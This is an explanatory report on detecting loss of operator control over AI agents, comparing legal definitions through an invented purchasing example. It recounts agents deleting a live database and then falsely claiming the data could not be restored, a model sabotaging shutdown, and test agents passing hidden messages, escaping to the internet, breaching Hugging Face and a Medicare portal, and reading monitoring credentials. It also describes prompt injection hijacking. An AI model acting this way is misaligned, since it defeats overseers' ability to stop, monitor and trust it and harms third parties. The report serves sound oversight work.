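# Detecting loss of effective operator control over a deployed AI system

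## Who controls a deployed AI system, and who answers for it?

An organisation has effective control over an AI system when it can, in practice, keep the system within the tasks and permissions the organisation has set, and can interrupt, contain or reverse the system's actions in time. Legal responsibility depends instead on who runs the system and under whose authority, so a company can remain responsible for a system it no longer effectively controls. Someone outside the company who receives an odd email or an unexpected bill may notice the problem before anyone inside checks the logs.

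AI agents have made this a practical problem. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or an email account. Most agents are built on a large language model, as chatbots are. A chatbot's mistake has no effect until a person acts on it, but an agent may act on its own mistake, for example by signing an order, before anyone reviews it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, notes that agents run without continuous human intervention and that some start further agents to handle parts of a task.

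Wexcombe, an invented furniture maker, uses an agent to buy timber and fittings. One firm trained the language model. Another built the agent around that model and runs it on its own servers. Wexcombe rents the agent, tells it what to buy, and gives it a login to the purchasing system, a mailbox and the power to place orders.

Wexcombe is the operator because it runs the system, sets its tasks and permissions, and ought to be able to stop it. The other two firms are developers because each built part of what Wexcombe uses. Article 3 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence (European Commission online edition), calls the developers "providers" and Wexcombe a "deployer", meaning a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that when an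 agent is built on another firm's model, the law regulates the model and the agent as two objects, with separate duties for the provider of each and a further set for the deployer.

The division of labour also means that the vendor and the customer hold different evidence. Parnes (2026) observes in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that when a vendor hosts the agent, the vendor holds the trajectory, which is the full recorded sequence of the agent's outputs, tool calls and results during a task, and the customer holds the audit logs. Wexcombe's audit logs show only which account did what in Wexcombe's own systems. Parnes co-founded a security company and was writing an opinion piece, but this point follows from where the software runs.

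### Control as a loop

Safety engineers have long treated control as a loop in which a controller acts on a process through actuators and learns about its state through sensors. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) takes a method that uses this loop in safety-critical industries and applies it to AI. The controller here is a person or a team, whose actions depend on an understanding of the process that can be out of date. The operator's loop has four steps: set limits, observe what the system does, judge whether it is acceptable, and intervene if it is not. Any step can fail while the others appear to work.

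Suppose Wexcombe caps the value of each order but doesn't think to cap the length of a contract. A timber merchant offers its best price for a three-year commitment, and the agent accepts. The logs record the contract, the buyer who reads them understands it, and the stop command works, but the limits were incomplete. The six agencies describe a similar weakness in a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, whose owner reviewed its permissions once, on the day of deployment. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to begin by listing all of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. An operator could use the same list, because it cannot limit a connection it has forgotten.

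An operator can lose sight of what an agent is doing even when the limits on the agent are sound. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent's tools may act outside the boundary that the operator monitors, and that agents' logs are often so long and repetitive that it is hard to find anything useful in them. A dashboard that shows no problems may therefore mean only that the problems weren't recorded. Wexcombe's purchasing system, for example, might show an order from the agent's account at 02:14 but none of the forty steps that led to it.

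A buyer who has approved five thousand sensible orders will probably approve the next one without exercising much judgement, and an agent can produce orders faster than anyone can read them. Each click is still recorded as an approval, so the file will later appear to show oversight.

Finally, intervention can come too late. The buyer may correctly identify a bad order at nine in the morning and halt the agent, but the merchant already cut the timber at seven. Intervention can also be delayed because only the hosting firm can revoke the agent's credentials and its support desk is closed until Monday. Barrett and colleagues list four ways a control action can go wrong: the controller omits it when it is necessary, takes it when it is unnecessary, takes it at the wrong time, or continues it for the wrong length of time. They expect timing and duration to be especially hard to get right when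 people control AI, because people and AI operate at different speeds.

The loop can also fail when every component works. Imagine that Wexcombe reviews its purchases every Friday, a routine that suited a human buyer who placed ten orders a week, but its agent now places ten an hour. The reviewer is competent and the agent works as designed, yet four days of orders can go out before anyone looks at them. The method is good at finding this sort of mismatch. However, Barrett and colleagues worked out the details only for a simple arrangement with a human controller, and left interactions among several agents for later work.

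### Why responsibility stays with the operator

When the control loop fails, no duties pass to anyone else. The EU AI Act defines a deployer by its authority over the system, and Wexcombe keeps that authority for as long as it chooses to run the agent, even if it exercises it badly. The agent cannot become the deployer, because the Act reserves the roles of provider and deployer for people and organisations.

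Such a rule also has a practical reason. Wexcombe chose to give the software a purchasing account, set its permissions, and keeps the savings. If Wexcombe's duties ended whenever it lost control, a company that monitored its agent badly would have fewer duties than one that monitored it well.

Developers still have duties alongside the operator's, and contracts and liability law determine who pays for a particular loss. Contracts often lack detail on this point. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that a May 2026 workshop held by NIST, the US standards institute, with more than 400 participants, identified a need for stronger provisions on vendors' responsibilities and on notifying customers of incidents. A consultant writing for IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, describes a recurring misconception among companies preparing for the AI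 Act that oversight "is the vendor's job".

Some of the confusion comes from the word "operator". In the AI Act it covers providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors, so all three firms in the Wexcombe example would be operators. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) explains it as an umbrella term that lets legislators write provisions common to all these roles while each role keeps its own duties. American guidance uses the word more narrowly, for the organisation that imposes limits on the agent, which is the sense used here.

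### What EU law asks of a deployer

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission takes the preliminary view that the existing rules for AI systems and general-purpose models cover agents. The Act's most extensive duties concern "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI used in recruitment and credit scoring.

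For those systems, Article 26 (European Commission online edition) gives deployers duties that match the loop fairly closely. They must take technical and organisational measures to use the system according to the provider's instructions. They must assign human oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. They must monitor the system's operation and keep its automatically generated logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. If they have reason to think using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities.

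Providers share responsibility for oversight. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, they must supply a high-risk system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, notice anomalies, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it safely. The provider either builds these measures in or identifies them for the deployer to carry out. Because deployers follow the provider's instructions when monitoring the system, their checks can easily miss a danger the provider did not foresee.

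The duty to keep logs also has a gap, because it covers only logs under the deployer's control. It may well not cover a trajectory stored on the hosting firm's servers. A company that wants access to that record after an incident should write that access into the contract.

Wexcombe's timber purchases would probably not come under Article 26. Nannini and colleagues classify an agent that screens job applicants as high-risk, while one that processes invoices becomes high-risk if it assesses creditworthiness. The article's duties also do not apply yet. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, moved the date for the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and some other high-risk systems have until August 2028. Until then, Article 26 is best read as describing what a careful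 operator would do anyway.

### Four explanations for one payment

Suppose Wexcombe's finance director finds a £40,000 payment to a supplier nobody recognises. The agent may have misread an invoice and entered the wrong supplier number. In that case, it produced a wrong output while doing its assigned job.

An employee may instead have told the agent to pay a friend's company, which would be misuse by a person. The six agencies give the example of an insider who asks an update agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both.

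An attacker may instead have hijacked the agent, perhaps by planting instructions in an email that the agent read (prompt injection). In the agencies' procurement scenario, the attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains all of the agent's privileges. The attacker can then change contracts and send payments without triggering an alert, and the audit logs look legitimate because every action came from a trusted account.

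The remaining possibility is that nobody asked for the payment. Wexcombe told the agent to keep the production line supplied, and the agent opened an account with a new merchant and paid a deposit, although company policy leaves the choice of new suppliers to staff. The agencies give the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts.

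Official categories have only recently begun to separate this last case from the others. In May 2026, *AI Incident Management*, a set of NIST slides by Raunak and Cihon (2026), proposed two groups: attacks on AI systems, and harm from misuse or malfunction. The second group combined hallucinations, criminal use and an agent's exploitation of loopholes in its goal. Five months later, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), guidance from NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, defined a "control incident" around significant actions that neither the operator nor an adversary had directed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that actions resulting from prompt injection therefore count as instructed, even though the wrong party gave the instruction. It also contrasts a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, with an ordinary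 cyber security incident, in which a system or its information is the target. An agent that breaks into another company's network causes both kinds of incident.

Wexcombe lacks effective control of an agent that has been hijacked, as it does of one that exceeds its task unprompted. The cause determines the remedy, which may be to correct a data error, discipline an employee, shut out an attacker, or reconsider what the agent is allowed to do. But the payment log entry is identical in all four cases. To tell them apart, Wexcombe needs the hosting firm's record of the instructions the agent received and the steps that followed (the trajectory).

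Even with a complete trajectory, people could sometimes reasonably disagree about whether anyone had instructed an action. For example, a manager might write "get the timber here by Friday, whatever it takes" and the agent might pay triple for a courier. The American definition sensibly covers implicit limits as well as explicit ones, but people can still disagree about what an operator had plainly implied.

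### When the developer is also the operator

Most of the cases that came to light in 2026 look different from Wexcombe's. Parnes counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four AI laboratories disclosed between July and October, all from training or evaluation. The company that built the model was generally also running it, since a developer has to run a model to train and test it. Many developers also use their own agents for office work. Under EU law, "putting into service" includes supply for a firm's own use, so a laboratory whose staff use its agent can be both provider and deployer of the same system.

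An AI system can run in three settings. In testing, the developer runs it to find out what it does. In internal use, it does real work for the company that built it. In commercial deployment, it does real work for customers like Wexcombe. The AI Act divides these settings slightly differently. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text, shows that research, testing and development fall outside the Act until a system reaches the market or enters service, except for testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial outside any laboratory or simulation to gather data on how the system performs its intended purpose. A test that the developer meant to keep inside a simulation, but in which the agent reached a stranger's live server, does not fit neatly into either the exempt testing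 or the real-world testing category.

The laboratories' cases are a poor guide to how often similar cases occur in commercial products. CISA, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, said that its joint guidance with NIST and NSA was aimed particularly at "pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards" and other high-risk, non-public systems ("SI" stands for super intelligence). A customer's agent normally has more safeguards and a narrower task. The three agencies say only that their practices may also apply to deployers.

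The cases show that agents can take significant actions that nobody asked for. They also bear on how quickly an operator would notice. A laboratory that runs its own model can record the whole trajectory, employs the people who trained the model, and can shut it down without calling a vendor. If such a laboratory is slow to recognise that an agent has left its authorised scope, there is little reason to expect Wexcombe to be quicker with audit logs alone. Wexcombe does have some advantages that a test environment lacks, such as accountants who reconcile payments every month and suppliers who telephone about strange orders. The count of 30 includes only cases that four laboratories found and chose to publish. The absence of similar reports from commercial operators could mean that their agents behave better, or that nobody has looked.

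## What counts as loss of effective control?

Whether an incident counts as loss of control can depend on the definition. In 2025 a commercial coding agent deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compared such cases with two definitions negotiated by large groups of experts in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*. Read literally, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI would count the deletion as loss of control because people could not reliably direct the system, but the International AI Safety Report's definition would not, because regaining control was simple.

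Other industries offer little help in defining "loss of control". Stix and colleagues found that the term can mean a car swerving off its driver's intended path, a remote pilot being unable to command a drone, or a radioactive source going missing.

### The definitions compared

The definitions differ partly because they serve different purposes. NIST, NSA and CISA wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents and have to respond when something goes wrong. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, gives its definition in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), which aims to explain the risk to policymakers. RAND, a research institute, wrote about emergency preparedness in July 2025. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on companies that develop the most advanced ("frontier") models, includes loss of control among its "critical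 safety incidents".

S. 2938, a bill that US Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss-of-control scenarios are. The EU Code treats loss of control as a risk that developers must assess and mitigate. Stix and colleagues quote RAND, the bill, the Code and the International AI Safety Report, and add their own graded scale.

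| Definition | What it requires | Must harm occur? | Must the system deceive? | Does hijacking count? | Must the loss last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, NSA and CISA: control incident | Significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight | No | No | No | No |
| The same agencies: near miss | An event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one | No | No | No | No |
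| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | A system diverges so far from its constraints that the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert unwanted outcomes | No fixed amount | No | Nothing excludes it | Only while the operator is unable to act |
| RAND | Oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI | Potentially catastrophic consequences | No | Nothing excludes it | No |
| Stix and colleagues | An event that is both severe and hard to interrupt | Yes, about $1.4 billion or more | No | Not among the causes they discuss | Hard to contain, or permanent |
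| SB 53 | Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | No, but a separate clause covers deception | Nothing excludes it | No |
| S. 2938 | Any one of seven kinds of behaviour, such as operating beyond the intended scope | Only for the seventh kind | No | Nothing excludes it | No |
| EU Code | A risk that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | No, but the risk must be "systemic" | No | Nothing excludes it | No |
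| International AI Safety Report | General-purpose AI operates outside anyone's control | No | No | Doubtful, since the attacker has control | Yes, no clear path to regaining control |

SB 53 does not define loss of control, so in practice whether an event falls under that clause depends mostly on whether it caused injury. The EU Code describes loss of control as a risk for developers to plan against, so it is awkward to use as a test of whether control has already been lost. The Senate bill lists seven kinds of behaviour, and the seventh is to "otherwise" behave unpredictably in a way that harms humanity. A lawyer could argue that the word "otherwise" means the other six must be harmful too.

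The American agencies' definition covers much more than hacking. According to National Law Review, their examples include unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and use of physical machinery. Wexcombe's agent could make such payments or send such messages on an ordinary working day.

### How much harm is enough?

Stix and colleagues divide events into three degrees. A "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be, the main example being human extinction. They do not count a Deviation as loss of control. They classify the deleted database as a Deviation, along with a purchase that OpenAI's web-browsing agent made for a user who had asked it only to find the cheapest option.

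The threshold between Deviation and Bounded loss is about $1.4 billion of economic damage. A 2011 assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion, and Stix and colleagues adjusted that amount for inflation. Even if Wexcombe's agent spent everything the company owned, the loss would be below this threshold.

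To test their scale, they reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four published definitions. Only 12 had enough detail to estimate economic damage. Eight of these fell in the Bounded range, four ended in human extinction, and the least damaging would cost about $30 billion. They infer that experts don't use the term for small events. But people who write scenarios tend to write about disasters, and the reviewers kept only scenarios whose damage they could estimate, so the absence of small cases is weak evidence about what the term should mean.

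The scenario chart also uses the same economic estimate for both of its axes, severity and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). It therefore has no place for an agent that does little damage but is almost impossible to stop. This case is important for an operator, since the damage may be small only because the agent's task is small.

The main argument for a harm threshold is that if every unwanted purchase counts as a loss of control, the authorities will receive thousands of reports and struggle to find the serious ones. Stix and colleagues also worry that false alarms will make people sceptical of the whole subject. They support their reading of the EU Code by noting that a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, which one deleted database does not have.

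Harm depends heavily on what an agent encounters. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, published in Eurasia Review, reports that the UK AI Security Institute found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 test runs in July 2026. The Institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the result is weak evidence about commercial products. In one run, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, but the maintainer refused it. Investigators found no resulting harm in any of the runs, so a rule that counts only harm would exclude all ten, including the one in which the maintainer's refusal prevented it.

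California's clause has the same weakness, because it would not apply to an agent that placed a thousand unauthorised orders and ignored every command to stop, as long as nobody got hurt. Even Stix and colleagues accept that contained failures may be early warnings of worse ones, and that control can be lost too gradually for anyone to say when it happened. The agencies' near-miss category is a better way to limit the number of serious reports, since it lets an organisation record small failures without labelling them the same as large ones.

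### Does the system have to deceive anyone?

No definition in the table requires deception in every case, but a separate clause of California's SB 53 covers a frontier model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The clause can apply even if nobody is injured, but the behaviour must occur outside tests designed to produce it and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

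An operator can usually find an ordinary fault by reading the system's records, but deception corrupts those records or the operator's understanding of them. In the database case, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that the agent created more than 4,000 fake user records after the deletion and wrongly stated that nobody could restore the data, which delayed recovery. They interpret this as deception the model used to help complete its task, and as a rudimentary form of self-preservation.

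The facts also support a less dramatic reading. Language models often make false statements about matters on which they have no information, and a false statement about a database backup may be one of those. To establish deception, an investigator has to show more than that the statement was false and inconvenient. Intent is just as hard to infer from an agent's refusal to stop. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe laboratory tests in which the research group Palisade found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Sabotage became less frequent when the researchers made it clearer that shutdown took priority, though some models still did it. Some of the apparent resistance may have been a conflict between two instructions.

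The developer needs to know which explanation is correct, because one calls for a clearer prompt and another for changes to the model. The person trying to stop the system has the same problem either way. If a definition depends on proof of scheming, that person may have to wait weeks after an incident to learn whether control was lost. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues sensibly list scheming and deception as warning indicators and leave them out of the definition.

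### Does a hijacked agent count?

By excluding prompt injection, the agencies separate the agent's own conduct from an attacker's. This distinction matters because if nobody directed the agent, there is no attacker to shut out, and every other copy of the same model may do the same in similar circumstances.

An article in Eurasia Review makes the related argument that an agent's permission to use a tool may cover more than its task authorises. For example, a purchasing agent's task may authorise it to compare offers but not to place an order. If it orders anyway, a security team that searches for stolen passwords or an intruder will find neither, and may close the case.

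MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST may split its main incident-response guidance into one part on cybersecurity incidents and another on misuse and malfunction, much as its May 2026 slides did. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still uses "SI incidents" for both. US agencies now write "SI" instead of "AI" because of an executive order described in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. An "SI incident" is therefore any AI incident, and an "SI control incident" is the narrow kind.

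The exclusion depends on a fact that investigators often lack when they start. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises a sponsored article in which an expert at BeyondTrust, an identity security company, argues that an agent's intent is usually unknown when the incident occurs. The investigator instead has an identity, a set of permissions and a log of actions. Rerunning the task may not settle the question, because an AI system can produce different outputs under similar conditions. Participants raised this problem at the NIST workshop, according to ExecutiveGov.

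Parnes calls the exclusion a blind spot for the organisations that an agent harms. A supplier needs help with a server that an agent has damaged, whether or not a third party planted the instruction. Parnes and BeyondTrust both sell security products, but their objection holds for anyone who has compared the log entries and found them identical. Cases can also be mixed, with an attacker's message prompting one unauthorised action and the agent then taking others that the attacker never requested.

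The exclusion suits statistics and research into how models behave, where people can wait for a full investigation, but it is a poor test for deciding whether to start one. An operator should treat every unexplained action as a possible control incident and reclassify it if evidence of an attacker turns up.

### Does the loss have to last?

The International AI Safety Report treats control as lost only if there is no clear path to regaining it. Researchers who met in Singapore in 2025 adopted almost the same test. People recover from most failures of machinery, and engineers, insurers and courts already deal with them. A failure from which nobody can recover needs a different kind of preparation, so it makes sense to have a separate name for it.

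Permanence is a poor test for an operator, though, because nobody can confirm it while the event is under way. "No clear path" is also vague. Stix and colleagues discuss a RAND scenario in which an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. A path to recovery existed but was far from clear, and Stix and colleagues classify the scenario as Bounded loss.

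They also divide persistence into how hard it is to stop the system from taking further unintended actions and how hard it is to stop the process it has already begun. When Wexcombe halts its agent, a lorry full of unwanted timber may still be on the road, and someone has to telephone the driver. An operator that measures only how quickly its agent halts will overestimate its control.

### A standard that needs no finding of intent

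For an operator, the most useful standard of effective control is that the people accountable for the system can prevent, interrupt or contain out-of-scope actions within the time available. The definition by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues is close to this, since it also depends on what the operator can do. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) uses similar ideas in its framework for AI incidents, which evaluates systems on observability and controllability, meaning containment. Neither the definition nor the framework requires finding out what the system was trying to achieve.

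"Time available" means the time until the effect becomes irreversible or too costly to reverse, and it varies with the action. If a supplier confirms orders at five o'clock, Wexcombe has until five to withdraw one. It cannot withdraw an email once it is sent, so it has effective control over emails only if it can stop them before then. According to MeriTalk, participants in the NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react. In such cases, an automatic spending limit can meet the standard if accountable people set it and the agent cannot change it.

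The words "accountable people" also matter. If Wexcombe depends on the hosting firm to revoke credentials, a contract requiring the firm to reply within two working days does not give Wexcombe control over an agent that spends money at night.

Under this standard, a control incident differs from a loss of effective control. An agent may take an unauthorised action that its operator easily reverses, in which case an incident has occurred but the operator still has control. An operator who has no means of stopping an agent has lost effective control, even if the agent has behaved perfectly so far. The standard has drawbacks. Logs record an agent's actions but not the operator's ability to stop or reverse them, so someone has to test that ability. People will still argue about what was within scope. And because the standard ignores causes, an operator cannot use it to work out how to repair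 the fault.

### Four cases at Wexcombe

Suppose four things happen at Wexcombe, none of which injures anyone.

- **Exceeds its scope.** An agent with permission only to compare quotes orders £6,000 of oak. A buyer sees the confirmation, halts the agent and cancels the order without charge, all within an hour.
- **Continues after a stop order.** A buyer tells an agent to stop at six in the evening. It goes on ordering until the hosting firm revokes its credentials at nine the next morning, by which time Wexcombe owes £90,000.
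- **Hijacked.** A malicious web page causes an agent to pay £15,000 to a fraudster. Wexcombe finds out two days later and halts the agent immediately, but the bank cannot recover the money.
- **Approved unread.** For three months the staff who review an agent's orders approve every one without reading it. By luck, all the orders are within scope.

The table applies each definition to these facts, leaving aside that some were written for frontier developers and would not bind a furniture maker.

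| Definition | Exceeds its scope | Continues after a stop order | Hijacked | Approved unread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Yes, if the order is significant | Yes | No | No, though perhaps a near miss |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | No | Yes, overnight | Yes, for the payment | No |
| RAND | No | No | No | No |
| Stix and colleagues | No, a Deviation | No, a Deviation | No | No |
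| SB 53 | No | No | No | No |
| S. 2938 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU Code, read literally | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| EU Code, limited to systemic risks | No | No | No | No |
| International AI Safety Report | No | No | No | No |
| Practical standard | No | Yes, overnight | Yes, for two days | Yes, unless another check works |

None of the four cases counts as loss of control under the definitions from RAND, Stix and colleagues, SB 53 and the International AI Safety Report. Those definitions are meant for disasters, so Wexcombe could lose control of its purchasing every week without meeting any of them. The other definitions agree only on the ignored stop order, and they don't all agree on that if the EU Code is limited to systemic risks.

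The oak order counts as a control incident under the American agencies' definition and the Senate bill, even though Wexcombe dealt with it well. Wexcombe should still record it, because the agent did something it had no permission to do and may do so again when nobody is watching. But the record would be evidence that Wexcombe had control, not that it had lost control. The hijacking does not count as a control incident, even though an attacker could direct Wexcombe's agent for two days without anyone at Wexcombe knowing.

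The unread approvals clearly count as loss of control only under the practical standard. Most of the other definitions depend on what the system does, and this agent has done nothing wrong. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues mention the problem, crediting the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with a distinction between "active" loss of control, in which the system undermines human control, and "passive" loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. But their own definition begins with a system that diverges from its constraints, so it would not apply until the agent placed a bad order.

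Even here, whether Wexcombe has lost effective control depends on how the rest of the business works. If its accountants check each invoice against a list of approved suppliers before paying it, the company can still stop a payment to anyone not on the list, but it cannot stop the agent from signing a three-year contract with an approved supplier.

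## Who noticed first in the cases of 2026, and how long did it take?

The incidents disclosed in 2026 involve two measurable delays, and a company can be quick at one but slow at the other. The detection lag is the time from an agent's first unauthorised action until its operator recognises it. The notification lag is the time from that recognition until the operator tells the affected party or the authority.

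Almost all the cases come from tests, most of them run by the model's own developer.

### Missed warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. The tests measured how well two models could find and exploit security weaknesses. An experimental model for internal research did most of the damage. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers use with more safeguards. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August.

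The trouble began two months earlier, on 8 May, when an agent in a training run tried and failed to get online for a task that required the internet. Within days, agents were leaving notes for one another on an internal service that supplied them with software packages, and by 26 May some had reached the internet without permission. Around that time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the service as a message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. This is the earliest sighting by a person in OpenAI's account.

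A month later, on 27 June, a security monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to agents in an evaluation called ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The monitoring tool worked that day, and the responders found the right evaluation and the message board, but they misjudged whether the behaviour was acceptable. ExploitGym tasks involve attacking computer systems, so an agent probing a network probably seemed to be doing its job. A purchasing agent probing a network would look much stranger in most companies.

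Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overwhelmed the package service and it went down. Monitoring raised an alert on 5 July, and this time responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that agents had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline that day and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker on 6 July and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

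OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. But the responders had linked the board to ExploitGym on 27 June. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference for a chronology in which OpenAI deleted the agents' messages after the outage. Some people at the company evidently knew about the board, but the knowledge did not reach the people who could have acted on it.

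The July response also treated the problem mainly as a software flaw. The flaw was real and OpenAI fixed it quickly, but the agents still tended to look for a way out when they got stuck, so they found another one.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the intrusion. Stopping that run might not have prevented the intrusion, because later runs used the same service, but investigating why the agents were behaving this way might have.

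### How OpenAI learned what its agents had done

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face noticed, and on 16 July it disclosed that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI says it did so on 17 July, while Willison says it was on 16 July, the day of the disclosure.

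On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected to the package service, but nobody yet linked this to Hugging Face. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside company, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to an attack on its own systems, and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. After the two companies compared their findings, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible for the attack.

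Hugging Face noticed the intrusion at least four days before OpenAI did. OpenAI's discovery was partly luck. The alert of 19 July came from a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's internal systems, which OpenAI says played no part in the intrusion at Hugging Face. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems, OpenAI might have learned of the intrusion only when Hugging Face traced it back. According to Axios, the agents also read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. With more time, they might have been able to interfere with the monitoring.

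Containment began within hours. On 20 July responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and blocked ExploitGym from running. Shutting down the models took longer. Staff reported by 23 July that all work with the experimental model's family had stopped, but on 29 July they found and shut down another version that was still running. OpenAI recognised its agents' involvement on 20 July, told Hugging Face the same day, and told the public on 21 July.

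The detection lag depends on where the count starts. It was nine days from the start of the intrusion on 11 July to 20 July, and twelve days from the agents' return to the internet on 8 July. Counting from 26 May, when agents wrote a file to Hugging Face's site using someone else's exposed credentials, gives 55 days, although OpenAI has found no evidence that this earlier activity was connected to the July intrusion. Nine days is the fairest figure for the intrusion itself. The longer figures better describe how long OpenAI's agents had been exceeding their limits before the company understood what was happening.

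OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, which examines the models' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after learning what to look for. The security team had also received an alert two weeks before the breach.

### The Medicare portal

While these warnings were accumulating, another OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This too happened during internal training and evaluation, with an experimental model without the safeguards of OpenAI's products. The agent's task was to research spending on medicines, and it retrieved both public statistics and non-public files. OpenAI has found no evidence that it saw anyone's medical records.

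A minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case in parliament on 23 November, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the sequence. In Australian Eastern Standard Time, it ran as follows:

- **19 June, between about 4 and 5 a.m.:** The agent enters the portal, which the government agency Services Australia runs.
- **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team documents the breach, after a review covering "billions" of evaluation and training runs.
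- **10 September, 2.42 a.m.:** OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia uses for security tips from the public.
- **11 September, 2.12 p.m.:** Services Australia's security staff find the email in a daily sweep of the inbox.
- **15 September:** They confirm that the portal has the weakness OpenAI described.

The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

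If all three dates are Australian, the detection lag is 54 days and the notification lag is 29, for a total of 83. Counting from the American dates for the breach and its discovery, 18 June and 11 August, to the email on 10 September gives 84 days, but it was still 9 September in the United States when OpenAI sent the email. Much of the detection lag passed before OpenAI began its review. According to the company statement in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI began looking through its earlier records after the Hugging Face incident. By 20 July the breach was already 31 days old, and OpenAI then took about 23 days to find and document it.

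OpenAI attributed the later delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It is reasonable to check before telling a government that someone has broken into its systems, since a false alarm wastes the recipient's time and may point its staff to the wrong place. But Services Australia could have used those four weeks to examine its own records, and the notice it received was still inaccurate. OpenAI wrote in its email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but the later statement reproduced by IT-Online lists credentials among the things the model retrieved.

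OpenAI apologised for its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (28 September 2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that it was better to inform people "even with partial information". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. Services Australia had a round-the-clock security operations centre but learned of the breach from a message in a public inbox.

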